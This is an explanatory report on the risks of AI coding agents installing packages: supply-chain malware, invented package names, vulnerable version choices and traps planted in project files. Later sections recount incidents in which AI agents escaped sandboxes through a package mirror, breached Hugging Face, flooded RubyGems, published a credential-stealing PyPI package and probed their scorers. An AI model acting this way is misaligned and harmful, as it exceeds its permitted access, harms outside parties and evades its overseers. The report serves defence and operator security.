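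pnpm groups its questions in a similar way. In strict mode it collects every release that is too new, transitive dependencies included, and asks about all of them once, before it changes any project files. It asks only in an interactive terminal. In an automated build it stops and lists the packages, which suits an unattended agent better. An agent with access to an interactive terminal could presumably answer the question itself, so the operator shouldn't count on a person having seen it.

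For work that runs overnight, Novita suggests that the agent record its request, drop that part of the task and continue with the rest. Someone reviews the request later, and the package is ready for the next run. With openpyxl, the export arrives untested and the developer runs the test the next morning, which is a minor delay. This approach would work badly for setting up an unfamiliar research system, where the agent may discover each missing package only after installing the previous one, and each would take another night.

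## How dangerous are the packages an agent installs?

Waiting overnight for someone to approve a package makes sense only if the package could do real damage. Some of the danger is the same whoever runs the install, because a malicious release of a popular library runs the same code for a developer as for an agent. Agents add to that danger by how they choose package names, versions and sources. How much damage a bad package does depends mostly on what it can access on the machine.

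### Malicious packages on the public registries

Sonatype, which sells protection against malicious packages, counted more than 450,000 new malicious open-source components in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments*. Most were on npm. The count is a poor guide to the risk of any one install, because attackers upload packages in automated batches and replace them when a registry takes them down. Most of these packages probably have names that few people would try to install.

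Sonatype's account of how the packages behave is more useful. Malicious code tended to run during installation, before the build finished or anyone started the program, and often on machines that held API keys and deployment credentials. Sonatype has a commercial reason to make the threat look large, but the biggest incidents of 2026 fit this description.

For most operators, the greater danger is a bad release of a package that people already trust. Even a small project depends on many such packages, and an attacker may need to take over only one. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a 2019 finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

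### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

On 11 May 2026, attackers did this to TanStack, which makes JavaScript libraries as well as the agent toolkit described earlier. According to GitLab's advisory database, a misconfigured workflow let an outsider's proposed change run code in TanStack's build system. The attackers used this to poison a cache that the project's own builds relied on, then read a publishing token from the memory of a build process, which let them publish the malware under TanStack's name.

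TanStack was one target of Mini Shai-Hulud, a May campaign that used a worm (self-spreading malware). Two related attacks followed in June. The TanStack figures below come from InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises the company's post-mortem. The figures for the whole May campaign come from *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, by the security company Mend, and the June figures come from Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026).

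| Attack | Packages | Malicious versions | Speed and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 11 May | 42 | 84 | Published in six minutes |
| All of Mini Shai-Hulud, 11–12 May | 172 | 403 | Published over 48 hours, on npm and PyPI |
| Miasma, 1 June | 32 | About 90 or more | About 80,000 downloads a week in total |
| Phantom Gyp, 3 June | 57 | At least 286 | Published in under two hours |

SC Media reports that the packages hit in May had over 518 million downloads. That figure presumably includes downloads of every version, so it doesn't show how many people got the malware.

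The May worm ran from an install hook and tried to steal credentials. According to Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud*, it looked for Amazon cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the secrets that companies keep in Vault and Kubernetes. It also added itself to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code to survive a restart. On some developers' machines it left a program that checked a GitHub token every minute and could try to wipe the user's home directory if someone revoked the token. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports GitHub's advice to treat any machine that installed an affected version on 11 May as compromised.

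The victims included companies with good security teams. OpenAI confirmed that the malware compromised two employees' devices and that the attackers stole a limited amount of credential material. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit the same day. Its *post incident review for tanstack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that outside investigators found no evidence of tampering with the code the company delivers to users.

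Miasma began when a malicious VS Code extension compromised a GitHub account, which the attackers used to insert code into 32 of Red Hat's packages, according to the company's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). Red Hat found no affected products. It hadn't released the web console that uses these packages while the bad versions were available, and its publishing process also removes install scripts. Security companies link the May campaign to TeamPCP, but the group had released its tools to the public before the June attacks, so a copycat may have carried them out.

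Even a careful developer would have had little chance of spotting these attacks during installation, because the names were correct and the packages came from their usual publishers. The TanStack and Red Hat releases even carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of which build system produced a file. Hartman explains that the records were accurate, but the attackers had added their own steps inside the genuine build system. The risk from this kind of attack depends on how often someone installs a fresh version and which credentials are within reach, and hardly at all on whether a person or an agent runs the install.

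npm has blocked install scripts by default since July, which would have stopped these payloads from running during installation. Attackers have other ways to run code early. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious releases of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's Python package for building agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes a credential stealer that ran every time Python started. The releases were available for about 45 minutes. At the package's usual 190,000 downloads a month, that window would see about 200 downloads, some of them of older versions. A minimum release age of one day would have kept both releases out.

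Agents may raise the number of fresh installs. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom Security, another vendor, found about 70 agent-installed packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on some developers' machines. The figures exclude transitive dependencies. They also include no count for people doing the same work, so they show that agents install many packages, but not that they install more than developers would.

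### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes suggest a package that doesn't exist. Usually the install fails, but attackers can exploit these suggestions through what security researchers call slopsquatting. They ask popular models many programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names in the answers, and publish malicious packages under some of those names. Anyone who later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's package.

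*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often language models name packages that don't exist. Sixteen models released in 2023 and 2024 wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript, and the researchers checked the package names against lists from the registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

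Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models have apparently caught up with the closed ones. None of the five beat GPT-4 Turbo, which had the lowest rate in 2024 at 3.59%, though Haiku almost matched it. Churilov left out the strongest models of 2026, and the newer models may have seen the questions in training, which would make their rates look too low.

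Churilov's first figures were about a quarter higher. Some of the names counted as invented were correct import names for packages published under a different name, such as PyYAML, which is imported as `yaml`.

All five models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which differ by one character from the name of a registered package. One malicious registration could therefore reach users of several companies' models. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident in April, but there was no detectable difference in registrations between published and unpublished names. At least one of the 25 registered packages carried malware. The others aren't necessarily attacks, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

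If 4.5% of the packages that models mention are invented, and 1.1% of those invented names have since been registered, then roughly one package mention in 2,000 leads to a registered name that a model invented. This assumes that models mention the registered names about as often as the other invented ones. The share would be higher if attackers registered the names that models invent most often. Only some of the registered packages would be malicious.

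### Does checking the registry help?

Churilov's models named packages without looking them up. An agent can look a name up, and it gets an error if it tries to install a package that doesn't exist. This should remove most invented names, but not the dangerous ones that an attacker has registered, because those names pass the lookup and install normally.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, try to deal with this by adding a second check. Their program first checks whether the package exists on PyPI, then flags it if its name and registry record look suspicious. A handwritten rule using two features did as well as their trained classifier, so an operator could probably build something similar without training a model. In their small study of models that run locally, the rate of invented package names was 0–10% on routine coding tasks but 40–73% on prompts written to bait the model. Anyone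 quoting a single rate should say which kind of prompt it came from.

Another proposal, *PackMonitor* (2026), monitors the text as the model generates it and stops the model from producing a nonexistent package name. It presumably has the same weakness once the attacker's package exists.

There is little evidence on agents. Bagmar and Saraf gave seven models a project that imported Celery, a well-known Python library, but didn't name the package in the project's documentation. The agents chose the right package every time. That's encouraging, but the test was easy because the package has the same name as the import. Nobody seems to have repeated Churilov's measurement with strong agents that can search a registry while they work.

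Agents do worse with addresses on code hosts. A GitHub address includes the owner's name, and a model that has only the project's name may guess the owner. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested seven models in Cursor's command-line agent. For one project, four of the models gave the same wrong address between 57% and 91% of the time, even though the agents could search for the real one. An attacker who registered that address could supply whatever the agent downloaded. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that when small models wrote install commands for Go, whose packages are often identified by a GitHub address, they invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they produced.

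An operator can block this route by allowing the package registries but not the code hosts. As described earlier, most vendors' default lists allow both.

### Which versions agents choose

A package can also be genuine but out of date. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. They compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people and looked up which vulnerabilities were public at the time.

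| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Share with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Of those, share fixable only by a new major version | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable dependencies introduced | 924 | 659 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents picked a vulnerable version for about 25 of every thousand dependencies, and people did so for about 16. A safe version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents' choices were also harder to fix, because the fix more often required a new major version, which often breaks existing code. People's vulnerable choices were more often critical.

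The last two rows may make agents look much worse than they are. Agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. Singla and colleagues don't know whether agents and people did the same kind of work. If teams gave security upgrades to people and new features to agents, people would fix more vulnerabilities no matter how well agents chose versions. Different tasks could also explain part of the gap in vulnerable versions, so the study is a reason to check the versions agents choose, but only weak evidence that they choose worse than people.

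One likely cause is that models reproduce old version numbers from their training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, asked ten models to write code for 1,000 Stack Overflow questions and to name a version for each library. Among the tasks where a model named versions, 37–56% included at least one version with a known vulnerability, depending on the model. The models tended to choose releases from 9 to 31 months before the end of their training data. Most of the vulnerabilities were also public before the training data ended, so the data could have included them. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying version limits from outside helped a lot.

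An agent that installs a package without naming a version mostly avoids this problem, but it will be among the first to install a malicious release. An operator can reduce both risks by requiring releases to be a short minimum age and checking them against a vulnerability database, neither of which depends on the model's memory.

### When the project's own files give bad instructions

An attacker who can edit a project's README or requirements file can target an agent even if the model invents no package names. Bagmar and Saraf tested this with Python projects that each contained a trap in the setup instructions, the configuration or the code. They asked agents using nine combinations of model and harness to install the dependencies and check that the project loaded, without mentioning security. They counted a trap as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing.

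| The trap | Runs that caught it, all nine combinations |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package | 268 of 270 |
| A plausible variant, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core` | 217 of 270 |
| An untrusted registry on an outside website | 30 of 90 |
| An extra package source hidden in `requirements.txt` | 25 of 90 |
| A version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| An error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

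The agents almost never fell for obviously misspelled package names, contrary to Novita's claim that agents don't notice them. Cursor's agent accounted for 28 of the 53 failures on plausible variants. Agents failed far more often when the package name was right but the source was wrong. Companies routinely tell pip to search an extra server, which may be why the models didn't treat the extra server as suspicious.

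A network policy that allows access only to PyPI would block the untrusted registry even if the agent judged it safe. A long default list of allowed domains may not, because an attacker could presumably host a registry in cloud storage that the list allows.

An operator can't assume that a model that catches untrusted registries in one product will also catch them in another. Claude Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted registry on the local machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. With the outside registry, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot, catching it in all 10 runs there and in none of 10 in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute these differences to Claude Code's pause before each command and to Copilot's security instructions.

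Extra instructions helped only with the danger they named. When Bagmar and Saraf told OpenAI's models to examine package sources, detection of the hidden source rose from 0% to 93%, but they still installed every vulnerable version. When separately instructed to look up known vulnerabilities, Sonnet detected them in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

The researchers also wrote a program that inspects each `pip install` command before it runs, checking the package's name, source, age and known vulnerabilities. It stopped 10 of the 11 traps they tested it on. It missed the one in which an error message recommends a package, because that package exists on PyPI, but every agent had refused to install it. The program wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages. Its score is high partly because the researchers designed it for these traps. It also doesn't check installs that name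 no package on the command line, such as `uv sync`.

### Are agents more careless than developers?

Bagmar and Saraf argue that an agent reads an instruction and runs it without the pause in which a developer might notice a strange web address. They didn't compare agents with people, though, and the evidence they cite suggests that developers make mistakes too. An old placeholder package called `sklearn` gets about 1.7 million downloads a month, which they attribute to developers who want `scikit-learn`. A misspelling of the popular package `tqdm` appears in more than 960 requirements files on GitHub. Developers also tend to judge a package by its reputation and seldom read its code.

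An agent can read a package's code before every install, which few developers would do for a routine one. In the runs where Opus refused the untrusted registry on the local machine, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that searched for keys and tokens and sent them away. But this is of little use unless the agent does it before installing. In another test, Sonnet installed the same package in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a security review, it identified the problem all 10 times, but the malicious code had already run.

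On this evidence, a strong agent is probably better than most people at noticing a misspelled package name. It is no better at recognising a hijacked release, and it seems unreliable on sources and versions unless something else checks them. The chance of a bad install per package may be similar for agents and developers, but agents could have a much higher chance per month if they install more packages.

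### The chance of a bad install and the cost of one

The expected yearly loss is the number of installs per year, times the chance that an install is malicious, times the average loss from a malicious install. The figures below are illustrative, not measured. They assume an agent installs ten times as many packages as a developer and that each install is twice as likely to be malicious.

| Who installs, and where | Installs a year | Chance that one is malicious | Loss if it is | Expected yearly loss |
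|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on a laptop with cloud and publishing keys | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | $2,500 |
| Agent, on the same laptop | 5,000 | 2 in 100,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent, on the same laptop, with checks that stop 90% of bad installs | 5,000 | 0.2 in 100,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Agent, in a disposable sandbox with no secrets | 5,000 | 2 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
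| Agent, in a disposable sandbox with customer records | 5,000 | 2 in 100,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 |

With these numbers, the agent is twenty times as likely as the developer to install something malicious in a given year, but its expected loss in the sandbox with no secrets is one twenty-fifth of the developer's. Moving the agent there reduces expected loss more than very good package checks on the laptop would. If the sandbox holds data valuable enough that a bad install costs $25,000, the agent's expected loss equals the developer's.

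The real incidents support the reasoning, though not the numbers. The May worm stole credentials and used them to spread, so it would have had little to steal or spread with in a sandbox that held none. Aikido notes that the November stealer ran with whatever access the build job had. A build job with no secrets would have lost very little.

However, these losses can come all at once. An operator whose sandboxes all install the same popular library may have no bad installs for years and then dozens within an hour. If each sandbox holds a different customer's data, that hour could be ruinous even if the yearly average looked acceptable. Such an operator has good reason to adopt a release-age rule as well.

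The calculation also leaves out harm after the work leaves the sandbox, such as when the agent's pull request puts a vulnerable package version on a public website. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox doesn't prevent this, so the operator needs to check the versions before anyone merges the change.

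## What agents have done with access to package systems

Checking packages protects an operator from code that strangers wrote, but not from an agent that uses the package system for something other than installing software. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic passed messages through a package server, reached the internet through it, and published packages of their own. Their developers intended none of this. It happened during training or testing, so it is unclear how likely a coding agent is to do the same in ordinary work.

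### OpenAI's package mirror

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, and it turns off internet access for some tasks. Those tasks may still need software, so OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to an ordinary package mirror, which it ran on its own network using JFrog's Artifactory. The mirror was meant to reduce outside access and make the system more reliable. For some tasks, agents could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

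On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent couldn't open the files because its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to make the mirror, one of the few tools it had, fetch outside material. The attempt failed but left a file on the mirror. The report's timeline dates the first file written there by an agent to 20 April.

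Like the agent that couldn't install openpyxl, the one with the spreadsheet should have reported what was missing and stopped.

On 12 May, another agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note on the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and began writing their own, and the notes gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the mirror, so they could do this without exploiting any flaw. By 26 May they had also used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

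Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that OpenAI had several chances to stop the breach. The dates come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the mirror during a cyber test | Traced an alert to the test and decided not to stop it |
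| 4–6 July | Used the mirror so heavily that it went down | Rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credentials and blocked the flawed functions |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw, and started a new message board | Had resumed the cyber tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets | Didn't know |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | Stopped the test, connected the activity to Hugging Face, and cut off the mirror |

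### The Hugging Face breach

The main events began in late June during ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit a security flaw. OpenAI ran the test with its production safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. Two models took part in the breach. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model run with reduced safeguards. The other, which was responsible for most of the activity, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release.

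Once on the internet, the agents found publicly exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. They used these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production servers. They took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI didn't learn of its agents' role until about a week after the breach.

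Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators looked almost entirely at the week of 7 to 13 July, and they had to rely on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, for much of the reading.

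According to METR, the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to write to the new message board. They first noticed one another because Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see what agents in other sandboxes had fetched. Docker blocks direct traffic between its sandboxes, but a shared mirror can connect them indirectly, even if the operator has only given the agents permission to install packages.

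OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack because they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the program that scored them worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

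### Attacks on the mirror itself

A mirror supplies software to many machines, so anyone who controls it may be able to control them too. On 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's store with its own, so that the machine it was supposed to attack in the test would start from that image. Any other machine that requested the image could also have received the altered copy, though OpenAI found no evidence that one did.

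On 13 July, agents used a malicious Ruby package to attack the mirror. A flaw in how Artifactory processed such packages let the agents run code on the server and steal the key it used to sign administrator credentials. Because a mirror has to process files written by strangers, an operator who uses one to shield agents from malicious packages also has to secure the mirror against them.

On 19 July, the agents escaped the container that ran Artifactory, gained control of the host machine, and moved into connected systems. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI says that this activity played no part in the Hugging Face breach, but it is still the clearest example of how much an operator can lose if the package server is connected to other important systems.

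### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first repair, in early July, used measures that many operators would choose. The company rebuilt the server, removed the shared credentials from new sandboxes, blocked the functions the agents had exploited, and restricted the types of request they could send. About two days later, the agents regained internet access through a previously unknown flaw.

After 20 July, OpenAI blocked the sandboxes from the mirror and then removed it from that environment. It also required every sandbox to run in a small virtual machine and, at first, denied all outgoing traffic. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Its new design has two independent layers of network control and measures to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. Artifactory had provided a way around the network controls, so OpenAI now treats supporting services as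 part of the boundary. OpenAI doesn't explain in its report how agents in these sandboxes will get packages without the mirror.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of the written reasoning that models produce as they work. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but its staff had already investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

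### The effect of impossible tasks

Agents used the mirror most often when they were stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

METR also found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, though some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Agents presumably spend longer on tasks they can't finish, so the extra time may explain part of the link between impossible tasks and looking for ways to cheat. Either way, an agent that reported the problem early and stopped would have had much less opportunity to find the board.

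OpenAI's training may have taught the opposite habit. Some training tasks broke because a tool failed or a setting was wrong, and OpenAI says that models received rewards in cases where they found an unintended way around the problem. In one such task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website that had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

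OpenAI had shown with codex-1 that it could train a model to report that something was missing by rewarding it for doing so. This only works if the developer knows which tasks are impossible, and nobody had noticed that the spreadsheet task was one of them.

### The RubyGems uploads

During the same week in May, RubyGems, the public registry for the Ruby language, received a flood of junk packages. It suspended new registrations on 12 May and reopened them four days later. Its maintainers first thought the flood was an ordinary attack. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* (2026) reported that existing packages were safe and existing users could still install and publish packages.

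In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, published on 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) blame a group of OpenAI's own agents for the attack. They date the first upload to 5 May and count more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May, five more later that month, and 83 on 18 June. SecurityWeek reported more than 500 packages at the time, while Mend, a security company involved in the response, reported tens of thousands in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. The gap may be partly explained by the fact that Kitts and colleagues counted the packages they attribute to the agents, while Mend counted everything in the flood.

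The agents seem to have used the registry to read web pages. A separate website, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for new Ruby packages. The agents got its servers to run code from their packages and collect public pages from British local government sites, then stored the results in new packages on RubyGems. Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, gives OpenAI's explanation that the agents had to fill in spreadsheets and write reports in an environment without full internet access, and used RubyGems as an improvised browser.

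According to Kitts and colleagues, the agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys through a flaw that nobody else discovered until July. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* quotes the researchers as saying the attack could have worked, but only under narrow conditions. RubyGems found no evidence that it succeeded, though the researchers can't rule that out. With stolen keys, the agents might have been able to publish under trusted authors' names, as the attackers did with TanStack's packages.

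### How certain is the attribution?

The researchers ran packages through an AI-text detector, which rated them as entirely machine-written. This suggests that a language model wrote them but doesn't identify a company. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as the author, but anyone publishing a package can use those letters.

In May and June, a large group of agents took over a neglected German wiki and used it to exchange answers and methods. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that the June packages on RubyGems sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Nearly 1,400 packages also mentioned a web service that the wiki agents had relied on heavily. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this overlap the most convincing evidence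 that OpenAI's agents were behind the packages, because OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. In a statement carried by The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, the company said they did so "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". RubyGems couldn't tell whether AI agents had made the packages, and OpenAI said it couldn't verify the attempt to steal keys. Kitts and colleagues had only the published packages, not the agents' written reasoning, so they don't know why the agents chose this method.

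OpenAI's word "benign" fits the agents' tasks better than their method, since they kept new users off a public registry for four days and ran code on a documentation site without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the researchers understood from people around RubyGems that OpenAI had never told the registry it was responsible. Willison thinks OpenAI either couldn't find the activity in its own records or found it and didn't tell RubyGems, and he sees both explanations as bad.

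RubyGems planned to tighten limits on new accounts and add a firewall before reopening registration. In its statement, OpenAI promised further investigation but named no specific change and did not explain how agents without full internet access were able to upload to RubyGems.

### Claude Mythos 5's package

OpenAI's agents used RubyGems mainly to get information, whereas Claude Mythos 5 published a package to carry out an attack. It was doing an exercise, built by an outside partner, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet. As is usual for such tests, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

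An AI model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for ways to pay for a phone number that would let it get one. That failed, but it eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. It then published three versions of the package, which 15 real systems installed. According to Anthropic's first report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, one of the victims was a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent credentials back to the model, which used them to get into a security vendor's database.

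Automated scanners got the package removed from PyPI after about an hour, so a rule against installing releases less than a day old would have protected anyone who used it. But a company whose job is to examine new packages can't wait a day.

Keeping publishing credentials out of the sandbox, as advised earlier, wouldn't have helped, because the model made its own account. A network policy that allowed access only to package registries, including PyPI, probably would have helped, because it would have blocked the email provider the model needed to register. A policy that allowed only downloads would also have stopped the upload. But the agents on RubyGems reportedly got around its email confirmation, so an operator shouldn't rely on a registry's sign-up process to stop an agent from publishing.

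### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic initially described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted those statements as sincere. The company withdrew that judgement in a later assessment. It now says the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

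The change rests partly on an experiment in which Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the original run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then admitted more often that it might cause harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In this case, an operator could not have relied on the agent to notice that it had left the sandbox.

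Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their rate against real systems could be much lower, but Mythos 5 had also said its environment was simulated when it attacked real systems. Anthropic is cautious about interpreting these rates.

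The exercise in the replication was also impossible to solve within its permitted scope. Anthropic found a similar problem in a fourth incident, from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. That model, at least, seems to have looked for a way to stop.

Anthropic has since added impossible exercises to its tests before release, tightened the isolation of its test environments, set requirements for partners who test models without safeguards, and asked METR to investigate. When Anthropic ran its monitoring tools on the old transcripts, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Any arrangement where a second model approves installs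 after reading the first one's explanation has the same weakness.

### How much this applies to ordinary work

The worst incidents happened under unusual conditions. Both companies had switched off protections and asked the models to attack something, and OpenAI let some of its agents work for far longer than its products allow. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

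In OpenAI's preliminary tests on ExploitGym, the harness and instructions it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. Codex also offers a second model that reviews risky commands, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. These results suggest that agents are much safer in Codex as sold than they were in the research environment.

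But an operator can't work out from a hundredfold drop how often to expect attacks, because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. If it was 20%, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or two attacks in every 1,000 runs, which is a lot for an operator with thousands of runs a day. The rate would presumably be far lower in everyday coding than in a hacking test. OpenAI compared its product setup with the short, generic instructions it uses for research models, so an operator whose harness has similarly short instructions may not get the full reduction.

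The behaviour doesn't require a hacking test. The agent in the spreadsheet case had an ordinary office task with a broken link in it, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. The RubyGems agents had similar work. These agents were still in training and ran without the product harness, so the cases don't show that a released agent would do the same. OpenAI's product figures come from ExploitGym, so the rate for blocked office tasks is unknown.

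The incidents are also very rare among the runs the companies have examined. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, involving seven runs. These counts don't give a useful rate, because most of those agents probably had no way to reach an outside system. An operator would want to know how often an agent with such access misuses it when its task is blocked.

### Was package access the weak point?

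One interpretation of the OpenAI case is that the mirror was at fault. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, so agents went through the mirror, the one complicated program they could reach that had outside access. It had several unknown flaws, let agents see one another's activity, and used credentials that many sandboxes shared. Repairs worked only briefly, and OpenAI eventually removed it. On this view, if an operator closes the network but leaves a mirror open, the mirror becomes the security boundary and must withstand attack as well as the sandbox does.

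The other reading is that the agents attacked the mirror only because they could reach it. Agents also used OpenAI's web cache to write to Hugging Face in May, and on 9 July one of them gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The German wiki case didn't involve packages, and Mythos 5 had an open internet connection that it wasn't supposed to have. In most of these cases, the agent couldn't complete its task as intended and its isolation failed. If OpenAI had used another shared service instead of Artifactory, the agents might well have attacked that.

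The second interpretation explains more of the cases, and the 93% figure supports it, but it doesn't show that the mirror was safe. The agents could only attack what they could reach, and a server that fetches files from the internet for many sandboxes at once is an unusually useful target. A curated mirror still controls which packages come in, but OpenAI's experience shows that it may do little to control what goes out, particularly if it fetches files on request.

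The two readings can lead to conflicting advice. Removing package access closes a route out of the sandbox, but it also leaves more agents without something they need, and blocked agents are the most likely to start probing. An operator who only removes the package mirror could therefore see more attempts to find a way out, even though fewer routes exist.

A simpler source of packages would reduce this conflict. The operator can copy a fixed set of package files into each sandbox for pip to install, so that agents share no server and nothing fetches outside files for them. If a mirror is unavoidable, each sandbox should have its own credentials, and the mirror's internet access should be limited to the registries it copies from. Some agents will still need a package that isn't there, so the operator needs to accept "I can't do this without openpyxl" as a way to end the task and make sure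 that whatever scores or reviews the work doesn't treat it as a failure.

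## When changing the environment becomes changing the agent's own limits

An agent changes its runtime both when it installs openpyxl and when it edits the list of commands it must ask about, but few operators would treat those changes alike. Separating packages from settings by file type is unreliable, because npm keeps its script approvals in an ordinary project file and a package can add a startup file. Two tests based on a change's effects work better.

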